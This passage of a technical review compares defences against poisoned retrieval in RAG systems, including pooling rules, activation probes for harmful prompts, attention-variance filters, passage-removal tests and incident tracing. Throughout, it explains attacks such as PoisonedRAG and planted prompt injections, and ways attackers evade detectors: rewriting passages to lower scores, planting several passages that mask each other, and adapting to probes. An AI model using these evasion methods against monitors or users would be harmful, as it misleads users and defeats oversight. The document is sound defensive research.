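| SAPLMA, which reads one fixed token | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| HaMI without the consistency check | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| HaMI with the consistency check | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
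| Mean of each feature | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

The maximum beat the mean on every combination of model and question set, and it beat the full version of HaMI on average with the two larger models. It was also far faster. With Llama 3.1 8B, generating an answer took an average of 0.40 seconds without a detector, 0.41 with the new detector and 13.73 with full HaMI. Across the three models, the new detector added a median of 0.5% to the response time, while full HaMI took 7 to 34 times as long.

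Fujikawa and Sato explain the advantage over the mean by dilution, the weakening of the training signal under averaging. If each feature responds to only s of the n members of a set, and the active members' vectors are equally long, they prove that

‖gradient with the maximum‖² / ‖gradient with the mean‖² ≥ (n/s)².

They also show that, for a given starting score, one small training step on a single set improves that set's score in proportion to this squared gradient. If each useful feature in a poisoned context responds to one passage, a step with the maximum would therefore improve the score at least 25 times as much with five passages and at least 400 times as much with twenty.

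Those factors make the practical benefit look larger than it is. The proof compares the two rules at identical weights and considers only one set's own update, whereas real training takes many steps on many sets. The experiments also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients and so probably cancels much of the difference. The measured gain was 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUROC. The proof also applies to correct answers, so the maximum strengthens the influence of a stray feature in a harmless answer too.

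Fujikawa and Sato found that the maximum did better than the mean in all 12 comparisons when they applied the learned layer before pooling, but worse in 9 of 12 when they pooled the model's raw vectors and applied the layer afterwards. A detector that uses reranker vectors should therefore probably transform each passage's vector before pooling, since the largest raw number in a vector has no particular connection with poison.

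On long answers of about 740 tokens, the maximum reached an AUROC of 0.783 with the 8B model and 0.739 with the 70B model. The mean reached 0.759 and 0.739, and the fixed-token detector only 0.647 and 0.637. The maximum and the mean may have tied on the 70B model because of how the answers were labeled. Fujikawa and Sato counted a long answer as hallucinated when at least 10% of its checked names and facts lacked support, so the standard assumption that a single error is enough did not hold. The mean has less of a disadvantage under that definition because it responds to how widespread the errors are.

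Neither detector solves localization. HaMI produces token scores, but its published comparisons measure how well it classifies whole answers. Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors to future work. With their design, an operator could find which passage supplied each feature's maximum and credit that passage with the feature's effect on the score. But the credit might be split, with passage 2 supplying the maximum for one feature and the travel blog for another.

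### Short evidence in very long prompts

Dilution is worst when the set is very large. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal vectors, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The set is a user's prompt, the members are its tokens, and the label is whether the prompt contains such a request. They trained most of the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts that contained a request among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

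Kramár and colleagues started with an attention probe, which averages token scores using softmax weights. It missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones. They therefore replaced the weighted average with a hard maximum, which harmless code around the request cannot lower. In this design, called MultiMax, each of several scorers, or *heads*, picks its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up those scores.

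| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Hard maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Hard maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Hard maximum applied to a probe trained with attention | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum over averages of ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

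The paper's account of the original fault is confusing. One passage attributes too many alarms on long prompts to softmax weighting, but in the results the attention probe raised no alarms on harmless long prompts and missed most attacks. These results fit the paper's other explanation, dilution.

The hard maximum fixed the misses but often created false alarms, since any harmless token in a prompt of 900,000 could score highly. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the maximum over windows, so one odd token has less influence. Part of the variation in the table may come from the thresholds, which they chose on short prompts. With a new threshold, the attention probe might have caught some of the attacks it missed.

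They also combined probes with a full language model, which examined only the prompts with uncertain probe scores. One combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The same arrangement could help when poison is rare, since a language model could examine flagged contexts before the system replaced any passages.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that softmax weighting and the hard maximum both rely too heavily on a few tokens. Each of their sets is an exchange between a user and an assistant, with one label for whether it contains harmful content, mainly about biological or chemical weapons. Harmless conversations between experts contain the same technical terms as harmful ones, so a probe that reacts to the single most alarming word flags both.

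The probe from He and colleagues averages the scores in windows of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows. The windows overlap, so all eight can come from one stretch of 23 tokens, but a single keyword is no longer enough to produce a high score. They penalise uneven scores only in harmless exchanges, because harmful ones may contain evidence in several separate places, and penalising that made detection worse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they report a true-positive rate 35.55% higher than that of strong existing probes. Their comparisons include the windowed design from the Gemini study. On more general conversations of about 300 tokens, the improvement over the closest earlier method was small, and some other probes did slightly better.

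These two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the better rule depends on how much of the set the evidence fills. Kramár and colleagues needed to find one short request in a very long prompt, whereas He and colleagues worked with exchanges of about 3,000 tokens, in which harmful intent usually runs through several sentences.

### From tokens to retrieved passages

The case against averaging carries over most directly to poisoned passages. One planted passage among twenty is sparse evidence, like one false date in a sentence, and averaging dilutes both in the same way. A maximum over passages should cause far fewer extra false alarms than a maximum over tokens did for Gemini, because going from five passages to twenty is a much smaller increase than going from a short prompt to 900,000 tokens.

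Methods that use windows of tokens are harder to apply to passages. Neighbouring tokens belong to the same sentence, but neighbouring passages in a ranking may come from unrelated websites, so HaMI's penalty on jumps between neighbours has no obvious counterpart. A detector also shouldn't require several suspicious passages, as the probe from He and colleagues requires several windows, because the Veldin Bridge context has only one suspicious passage. Both ideas make more sense inside a passage. A detector could require sustained evidence across a few sentences of a passage, such as passage 2, to avoid flagging a harmless page for one alarming phrase, and then take the maximum score over passages.

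A high score is easier to trace to its source with passages than with tokens, because a cross-encoder processes each passage separately. A language model's internal vector for a token contains information from earlier tokens, so a high score late in an answer may reflect an earlier error.

HaMI's consistency check could make poisoned answers harder to detect. It works because models tend to repeat true answers and vary false ones, and Fujikawa and Sato found that it lowers the scores of correct answers more than those of wrong ones. A successful attack breaks that pattern, since a generator misled by passage 2 may answer 1947 every time. *When Context Bites* reports that generators often give poisoned answers with higher average confidence than clean ones. A detector trained on ordinary hallucinations would then tend to rate the attacker's answer as trustworthy. Training on poisoned answers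 might correct this, but the check would still add a large delay.

An attacker can also rewrite passage 2 until its score falls, whereas a language model's errors aren't designed to avoid a detector. Good results on hallucinations therefore don't show that a pooling rule will withstand evasion. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

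### Labels from an automatic judge

All of these detectors need many labels, and a language model is the cheapest source. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate a language model's labels are on TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers based on supplied reference text. Up to six people labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence contradicted the reference text or lacked support in it. This rule is the standard MIL assumption, with the answer as the set and its sentences as the members.

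A strong commercial language model agreed with the final human labels on 74.9% of answers. About 35% of the answers were unfaithful, so calling every answer faithful would have been right about 65% of the time. Even after two rounds of training, a single human annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

Training on the judge's labels instead of human ones lowered the F1 score of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B detector only moderately, from 0.663 to 0.643. Testing on the judge's labels was much more misleading. A detector that prompted a language model with a few examples scored 0.929 against those labels but 0.692 against human ones, presumably because the detector and the judge made the same mistakes. An operator with few annotators would therefore do better to have them label the test set first.

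Long reference texts made detection harder. The fine-tuned detector's F1 score fell from 0.725 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.504 on those over 5,000. Five 100-word passages total roughly 3,000 characters and twenty total roughly 12,000, so a judge or detector that reads a large context at once would be working with text lengths at which detection was harder.

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, trained five probes on labels produced without human annotation. Llama 2 7B answered questions about a supplied text, and Mistral 7B labeled each answer by whether the text supported it. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.744 to 0.858 on 5,000 new answers. Mistral 7B apparently labeled the test answers too, so these scores mainly measure how well the probes predict its labels. Salehmohamed and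 colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy but did not check them against human labels.

For poisoning, what the judge checks matters even more than its error rate. Both judges check whether the answer agrees with the supplied text. The answer 1947 agrees with passage 2, so they could well mark a successful attack as clean. A judge that compares answers with a trusted reference would catch the false date, but it would also flag 1932. An operator who had trusted answers to every question would also have little need for the RAG system.

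### Confirmed attacks and unlabelled contexts

An operator may have confirmed a few attacks without being sure that any other context is clean. *Positive-unlabelled learning*, which is designed for such data, trains a classifier on known positives and an unlabelled set containing an unknown mixture of positives and negatives. No study found so far applies it to poisoned retrieval.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, describe a standard way to estimate a classifier's error without any negative examples. Let ℓ₊ be the loss on a context if it is poisoned, ℓ₋ the loss if it is clean, and π the share of all contexts that are poisoned. The estimate is

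π × [average of (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋) over confirmed attacks] + [average of ℓ₋ over unlabelled contexts].

The second term treats every unlabelled context as clean. The first term corrects for the attacks among them by assuming that these hidden attacks resemble the confirmed ones.

The formula needs a value for π, which an operator rarely knows. It also assumes that the unlabelled contexts are a fair sample of all traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 logged contexts are poisoned and the operator confirms 30. Removing those 30 from the log leaves 70 poisoned contexts among 99,970, so the share falls from 0.10% to 0.07%. Wang and colleagues found that this mismatch significantly harms the performance of methods that don't allow for it, and propose a correction.

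A harder problem is that the confirmed attacks must resemble the hidden ones. In the basic version of the theory, every attack is equally likely to be discovered. This isn't true when attacks are confirmed through user complaints, because users don't report failed attacks or many of the attacks that cause plausible errors. Some methods try to model this bias, but they need assumptions about how it arises. The operator could stage attacks to get more positive examples, but these would contain cues from the way they were constructed.

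When attacks are rare, treating unlabelled contexts as clean hardly affects a comparison of detectors. An operator can measure how often each detector scores a confirmed attack higher than an unlabelled context, without knowing π, the share of unlabelled contexts that are attacks. If the confirmed attacks are representative, the expected result is (1 − π) × AUROC + π/2. With π at 0.001, a true AUROC of 0.950 would appear as 0.9496. Choosing a threshold is harder, because some apparent false alarms may be undiscovered attacks. Wang and colleagues found no single best algorithm, and some early, simple methods did well.

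The nearest applications are again in hallucination detection, where the set is an answer and most answers have no label. HaloScope, described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), learns from unlabelled answers, which it treats as a mixture of true and false. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) combines the same kind of mixture with a small labelled set, for instance 32 examples. A similar method might classify whole contexts, but identifying the poisoned passage would be harder. Multiple-instance learning relies on clean contexts to show which passages are harmless, and finding the other-bridge page in an unlabelled context doesn't prove that the page is harmless.

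## Detectors that use no training labels or use passage labels

Labelling contexts takes more work than using no labels and less than labelling every passage, so the value of context-level labels depends on how well an operator could do with either alternative. Without labels, a detector can look for a passage that influences the generator unusually strongly, or remove passages and see whether the answer changes. After an attack, the operator can also start from the wrong answer and search for the text that caused it. These methods examine one context at a time, so they don't need labelled contexts where the planted paragraph and the other-bridge page appear separately. But they rely on assumptions about how poison behaves, and an attacker can violate some of those assumptions by planting several passages.

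### Passages that draw too much attention

If a few planted passages change an answer, they must have influenced the generator more than the other passages did. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, built the Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) on this idea. It estimates influence from *attention weights*, which measure how strongly a language model draws on each input token as it writes each token of its answer. Choudhary and colleagues treat these weights as a convenient proxy for influence and don't claim that they measure causation.

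The filter averages the weights over all of the model's layers and attention heads. If A_ij is the average weight from answer token i to context token j, the score of passage t is

Score(t) = sum of A_ij over all answer tokens i and the α most-attended tokens j in passage t.

The filter then converts each score into a percentage of the total:

share(t) = 100 × Score(t) / [Score(1) + … + Score(n)].

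Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and a version that counts every token. With a fixed α, a long passage can't get a high score merely by containing more words.

The operator sets a limit on the variance of the shares and a maximum number of passages to remove. If the variance exceeds the limit, the filter removes the passage with the largest share, recalculates the shares and checks again. It stops when the variance falls below the limit or it has removed the maximum number. Suppose passage 2 in the Veldin Bridge context has a share of 40% and the other four have 15% each. The variance is 100, above the limit of 26.2 that Choudhary and colleagues used, so the filter removes passage 2.

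That limit is less sensitive in larger contexts. If one passage stands out and the others have equal shares, the variance is (p − 100/n)²/(n − 1), where p is the large share in percent and n is the number of passages. For the variance to exceed 26.2, the passage needs about 30% of the attention in a context of five passages (1.5 times an equal share) and about 25% in a context of ten (2.5 times an equal share).

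The method needs no training, but it does need contexts believed to be clean. Choudhary and colleagues set the limit at the mean variance of those contexts plus one standard deviation. If the variances were normally distributed, about 16% of clean contexts would exceed the limit and lose a passage. Choudhary and colleagues accept these errors because losing one good passage out of ten rarely changes the answer.

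Their main experiments used ten passages, one of them planted, and let the filter remove at most one. The table shows some of the results for the version that counts every token. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about recent news. A prompt injection is a planted instruction to give a particular answer.

| Generator, attack and questions | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Correct without filter | Correct with filter |
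|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompt injection, RealtimeQA | 88.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B, PoisonedRAG, RealtimeQA | 23.4% | 8.6% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG, RealtimeQA | 26.6% | 9.2% | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, PoisonedRAG, NQ | 5.8% | 3.6% | 56.8% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B), prompt injection, NQ | 33.0% | 19.3% | 33.3% | 38.6% |

The filter helps most when the attack is strong. In the fourth row, it prevented few attacks and lost more correct answers than it saved. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on average. The GPT-4o row is encouraging for operators who can't access their generator's attention weights, because Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral 7B's instead.

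In an earlier version of the paper, which tested two generators on three sets of questions, the filter removed the planted passage in 81–100% of cases for prompt injection but in only 47–97% for PoisonedRAG. The length of the PoisonedRAG passages may have helped the filter. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the planted text twice in each passage to make the attack stronger, so these passages averaged about 370 to 390 characters, compared with about 190 for clean ones. With Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, the filter found 77% of the PoisonedRAG passages when it counted every token and 47% when it counted only the top five. But the top-five version did slightly better in some other tests, so length can't be the main explanation.

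The variance works less well as a test for whole contexts. Given a clean and a poisoned context for the same question, picking the one with the higher variance as the poisoned one was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This test included only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system.

The filter also needs a majority of clean passages that agree on the right answer, with at least two that support it. The Veldin Bridge context doesn't meet this condition, because only the town history gives the year 1931. If the generator answered 1931 despite the poison, most of its attention might go to the town history. The filter would then remove the only correct source and leave passage 2 in place.

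Planting more passages also weakens the filter, because several of them receive attention and the shares become more even. With four planted passages out of ten, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 32.7% of the time. An attacker can also rewrite a passage to lower the variance while keeping the false answer likely. When Choudhary and colleagues did this for 20 questions per dataset, the attack succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most. The attack required access to the model and the other retrieved passages, and up to about three hours of computing per question.

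The full procedure from Choudhary and colleagues needs extra runs of the generator, although they describe the signal itself as needing none because the generator computes attention anyway. The procedure scores the passages once to sort them, which reduces the effect of their position in the prompt, and then scores them again in the new order. With a maximum of one removal, this adds one run if the filter removes nothing and two if it removes a passage.

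### Adding context labels to attention

D-SCAN, the detector in *When Context Bites*, also measures attention, but it is trained on contexts labelled clean or poisoned. Like CEG-RAG, it learns from context-level labels, but it doesn't use multiple-instance learning. It computes a short list of attention statistics for each context and classifies them with a linear classifier trained on those statistics.

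The main statistic is the *entropy* of attention over the passages, which is high when attention is evenly spread and low when a few passages dominate. D-SCAN adds up the attention each passage receives and divides by the passage's length. If w_k is passage k's share of the resulting values, the entropy is

H = −(w_1 log w_1 + … + w_n log w_n).

Five equal shares give an entropy of 1.61, using natural logarithms. If passage 2 has a share of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, the entropy falls to 1.23. The classifier combines the entropy with the variance and density of attention, and with similar statistics for individual tokens.

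Each clean test context contained five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The developers made the poisoned version by replacing two of them with PoisonedRAG passages. They also asked several language models to judge the same contexts without training, so the results show directly how much the labels added. The table gives AUROC on three sets of questions that need several pieces of evidence.

| Detector | Training labels | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
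|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | None | 0.536 | 0.526 | 0.525 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompted | None | 0.733 | 0.654 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | None | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | Context | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | Context | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |

D-SCAN beat the best prompted model by only 1 to 3 points with one answer per question. Its lead grew to 4 to 8 points with ten answers, but this required ten times as much generation. The choice of prompted model mattered far more, since Llama performed close to chance and the larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. An operator would have needed some labelled contexts to discover these differences, so even a small labelled test set could be useful, whether or not the operator trains a detector on it.

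Kumar and Sahaym found a serious flaw in the test data. Word count alone separated the planted passages from the clean ones with an AUROC of 0.999. D-SCAN's features contain some information about length. For example, if attention were spread evenly over the tokens, the token-level entropy would be the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is higher in a context with longer passages. But D-SCAN's scores are well below what counting words would achieve, so it can't have used length fully. A fair test would cut the planted passages to the length of the clean ones and retrain the classifier.

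It's also unclear whether passage-level or token-level attention statistics matter more. The developers conclude that the passage-level ones do, but the results vary by dataset. On 2Wiki, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.810 without the passage-level statistics and to 0.862 without the token-level ones. On HotpotQA, removing the token-level statistics did more damage, with an AUROC of 0.746 compared with 0.798 without the passage-level ones. On MuSiQue, the two results were nearly equal.

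The paper also proposes using the attention shares to locate the planted passage, but gives no accuracy figures for this. Training on context labels doesn't teach D-SCAN to locate passages, because its classifier receives only summary statistics for the whole context. If all five passages were planted, their shares might be as even as in a clean context. The test always used two planted passages out of five, so it doesn't cover this case.

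### Removing one passage at a time

A more direct way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it, ask the question again and compare the answers. RAGuard-ZKIP, the system in *RAGuard*, does this for every retrieved passage. If y is the answer with all the passages and y_−i the answer without passage i, the score of passage i is

A_i = [1 − cos(y, y_−i)] + λ × max(0, H − H_−i).

The first part measures how much the answer changes. A sentence encoder turns both answers into vectors, which are compared by cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The second part compares the generator's uncertainty with the passage (H) and without it (H_−i), and adds to the score only if removing the passage makes the generator more certain. The developers set λ to 0.5 and removed the passage with the highest score.

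The test needs the probabilities that the generator assigned to its answer's tokens, but no labels, correct answer or internal vectors. A five-passage context takes six generator runs, one with all the passages and one with each passage removed. An operator with a local model can run the five removals as a batch, which reduces the delay but not the computation.

For the Veldin Bridge, removing passage 2 changes the answer from 1947 to 1931, while removing the engineering article does not change it. The test could miss even this easy case because a sentence encoder may give similar vectors to "The bridge opened in 1947" and "The bridge opened in 1931", which differ by only one number. The developers acknowledge that the test can miss a date that is wrong by a year.

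A correct passage can also have a large influence. If the generator answered 1931 and only the town history supported that date, removing the town history might change the answer to 1947. The town history would then score highest on the first part. The second part is supposed to distinguish such passages from poison, on the assumption that poison makes the generator less certain. But if poisoned answers tend to come with higher confidence, as D-SCAN's developers found, removing the poison would often raise uncertainty, and the second part would contribute nothing. RAGuard-ZKIP's developers planned to test the two parts separately but have not yet reported results.

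Several planted passages that repeat one claim can mask each other's influence. Suppose the attacker also replaces the travel blog with a second paragraph dating the bridge to 1947. Removing either planted paragraph leaves the other, and the generator still answers 1947. Both paragraphs get low scores, and the highest score may go to a harmless page whose removal only changed the answer's wording. The test would have to remove both planted paragraphs at once to expose them. There are 10 possible pairs among five passages and 190 among twenty. If five of the twenty passages are planted, there are 15,504 possible groups of five.

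The developers propose removing the top-scoring passage and repeating the test on the rest. With two planted passages, this works if the first passage removed happens to be planted, because the remaining one is then no longer masked by another planted passage. With three, the first two passages removed must both be planted. The released code includes this procedure and an experiment with two to four planted passages, but the paper gives no results for it.

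An experiment with other tools suggests that mutual hiding occurs in practice. In a study of how to trace poison after an attack, Zhang and colleagues tested two general methods for identifying which parts of a context produced an answer. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one part at a time. With five planted passages per question on NQ, it missed 33–52% of the poisoned passages, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 30–47% of the clean ones. ContextCite removes random groups of parts instead, and both its error rates were between 24% and 36%. Mutual hiding could plausibly explain the misses, although Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number of planted passages for these tools.

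RAGuard-ZKIP reports much better results than this, with an attack success rate of zero in every test of the removal step, but there were few attacks to stop. On NQ with 10% of the documents poisoned, poison reached the context for only 69 questions. The rates in the paper imply that 7 of these attacks succeeded with an ordinary retriever and 5 with the trained one. With 30% poisoned, they imply 10 and 13 successes out of 190. Zero successes in 69 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The main experiments also placed at most one poisoned document in each context, so they did not cover contexts with several, where the removal test is weakest.

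### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

RAGOrigin, by Zhang and colleagues, takes a question and the wrong answer a user reported, and searches the knowledge base for the passages responsible. A context-level label doesn't include that wrong answer. The method needs no examples of poisoned passages and no access to the internals of the retriever or generator.

RAGOrigin first selects a set of candidate passages. It ranks the knowledge base by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups the size of the normal context. It gives the generator one group at a time, and another language model checks whether the new answer matches the reported answer. The search stops when half of the groups tested have failed to reproduce the reported answer. If the top five passages produce 1947 and the next five don't, the search stops with ten candidates. If the first two groups produce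 1947 and the next two don't, it stops with twenty. Searching beyond the original context can catch planted passages that just missed it and might enter it once the operator deletes the others.

RAGOrigin then computes three scores for each candidate u:

- *Retrieval similarity*, the similarity between the vectors of u and the question.
- *Question fit*, the average log-probability that a stand-in model, Llama 3.1 8B, gives to the question's tokens after reading u.
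- *Answer influence*, the average log-probability that the same model gives to the reported answer's tokens after reading u and the question.

RAGOrigin rescales each of the three scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the candidates, then averages them for each candidate. It then uses K-means clustering to split the candidates into two groups by average score and flags the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

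In the bridge example, the town history and the planted paragraph would both do well on the first two scores, but only the planted paragraph makes the answer 1947 likely. The other-bridge page would also have low answer influence, even if it had appeared beside the planted paragraph in every poisoned context. Knowing the wrong answer can therefore show which of two passages that always appear together is poisoned, which more context labels of the same kind would not do.

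Scoring each passage alone also avoids the hiding problem. A second passage that gives the date as 1947 doesn't lower the first one's answer influence, because the stand-in model processes each passage separately. But when an attack spreads a claim over several harmless-looking passages, as the one by Pereira and colleagues does, each passage may get a low score.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against nine attacks with five planted passages per question, using 100 successful attacks of each kind for each of five datasets. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean candidates and missed less than 1% of poisoned ones. When they removed the flagged passages, every attack's success rate fell to 1% or less. Tracing one incident took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in fees.

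RAGForensics, an earlier tracing system that asks a language model to judge each passage, did nearly as well as RAGOrigin when the attacker wanted a particular false answer. But on four attacks that make the system refuse to answer, it missed 61–80% of the poisoned passages on NQ and 54–87% on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instructions in the planted text, which mislead the judge as well as the generator. RAGOrigin doesn't prompt a model to judge each passage, which may be why these attacks affected it less.

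RAGOrigin needs the wider search. When Zhang and colleagues limited it to the original five passages on NQ, it missed 48% of the passages planted by the standard version of PoisonedRAG. This is probably because K-means always makes two groups. If all five passages are planted, it still puts some in the lower group, which RAGOrigin treats as clean. The AV Filter has a related weakness because it also needs clean passages for comparison.

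RAGOrigin always makes two groups, so it also flags at least one passage for every complaint. Like RAGForensics, it would probably flag the travel blog if the system had answered 1932. Its main tests included only real attacks, and Zhang and colleagues treat deciding whether an incident was an attack as a separate problem.

The copied question in the planted passages probably helped too, since a model can very easily predict a question it has just read. Question fit therefore comes close to measuring the cue directly. Answer influence is also a useful signal. Used alone, it missed almost no poison on NQ, although it wrongly flagged up to 15% of clean candidates. Zhang and colleagues also tried to hide the poison by adding clean text, text aimed at another question, or words optimised to lower the last two scores. On NQ, RAGOrigin still missed almost no poison and wrongly flagged at most 4%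 of clean candidates.

Tracing can't protect the first user who receives the wrong answer. It complements a detector trained on context labels and could also supply that detector with training data. Each confirmed incident gives the operator a poisoned context and a good guess at which passages caused the wrong answer, which is close to having passage labels.

### Training on passage labels

Passage labels distinguish the planted paragraph from the other-bridge page, but three experiments in *RAGuard* show that they don't guarantee a good detector.

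RAGuard-ZKIP created poisoned passages by having a language model rewrite passages that contained the right answer. Some rewrites added false statements, some reversed key facts and some introduced faulty reasoning. Each poisoned passage therefore had a genuine counterpart on the same subject and in a similar style. RAGuard-ZKIP trained BERT, a text classifier, on these pairs. On NQ, the classifier found only 22–23% of the poisoned passages, although about 85% of the passages it flagged were poisoned. On medical abstracts, it found 47–49%, and about 65% of those it flagged were poisoned.

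Those results are better evidence about the poison than about the labels. The similar text classifier in *RevPRAG* caught nearly all the poisoned cases, but the poison was separately written PoisonedRAG text. If an attacker changes only the date in an otherwise genuine account of the Veldin Bridge, the wording gives a classifier little to learn from, and a passage label doesn't supply the correct date.

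The second experiment gave a classifier information about each passage's influence. The developers computed eight features:

| Feature | Needs the correct answer? |
|---|---|
| Position in the ranking | No |
| Similarity to the question | No |
| How unusual the passage's vector is within the context | No |
| Similarity of the answers with and without the passage | No |
| Change in uncertainty when the passage is removed | No |
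| Change in the answer's word overlap with the correct one | Yes |
| Change in whether the answer matches the correct one exactly | Yes |
| Whether removal turns a wrong answer into a right one | Yes |

An operator who had the last three features would already know the right answer and would have little need for a detector. The released code can leave these features out, but the developers included them in this analysis, so the results are probably better than an operator could achieve.

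Even so, the results were modest. A simple logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.571. A neural classifier reached 0.814 and found 79% of the poisoned passages, but it also flagged 42% of the clean ones. If its errors were independent across passages, it would flag at least one passage in 93% of contexts with five clean passages.

The removal test had a perfect record, but the classifiers made many errors, even with passage labels, the two signals that RAGuard-ZKIP uses to score passages, and six further features. Part of the difference may come from the generator, since the classifiers' developers computed the features with the much smaller FLAN-T5-small. The two tests also measure different things. The classifier has to find every planted passage, including those that had no effect on the answer. The removal test counts as successful whenever the final answer isn't the attacker's, even if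 it removed the wrong passage or the attack would have failed anyway.

In the third experiment, the developers used passage labels to train the retriever. For a question q with a genuine passage g and its poisoned rewrite b, the loss is

L = max(0, sim(q, b) − sim(q, g) + 0.2),

where sim is cosine similarity. This is the same kind of loss as in *RevPRAG*, with a margin of 0.2. The table gives the number of successful attacks implied by the published rates, without the removal step.

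| Share of NQ documents poisoned | Questions with poison in the context | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary retriever | Attacks that succeeded, trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 |

The paper emphasises the improvement at 10%, but the trained retriever let more attacks through at the other three levels. The numbers are too small to show that training did harm, and they don't show that it protected the system. Training did improve ordinary retrieval. At 10%, the share of questions with the genuine passage among the top five rose from 25.9% to 31.9%. Training on the genuine passages may have made the retriever rank useful text higher without making it much better at excluding poisoned text.

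None of these experiments compares the same detector trained on passage labels and on context labels. Moradi and colleagues could do this with the data from CEG-RAG. Until someone does, the main differences between the methods are practical. The table leaves out accuracy because each detector was tested on different poisoned passages and questions, with different generators.

| Detector | Labels needed | Model access | Extra model calls | Names the passage? | Main failure |
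|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV Filter | None for training, but clean contexts to set the limit | Attention weights, possibly from a stand-in model | One or two generator runs, if it can remove one passage | Yes | Several planted passages, or a single correct one |
| Removal test (RAGuard-ZKIP) | None | Answers and token probabilities | One generator run per passage | Yes | Planted passages that repeat one claim |
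| Tracing (RAGOrigin) | None for training, but a reported wrong answer | Answers, plus a stand-in model | None before a complaint, then one run and one check per group and scoring of each candidate | Yes | Blames harmless passages when there was no attack |
| RevPRAG | Answer | Generator's activations | None | No | May confuse ordinary mistakes with poisoning |
| D-SCAN | Context | Attention weights | None for one answer, nine for ten | Proposed but not measured | May rely on passage length |
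| CEG-RAG | Context | Reranker's internal vectors | None | Yes | Probably poison unlike its training examples |
| Text classifier (BERT) | Passage | None | None, apart from the classifier itself | Yes | Poison that closely imitates genuine text |
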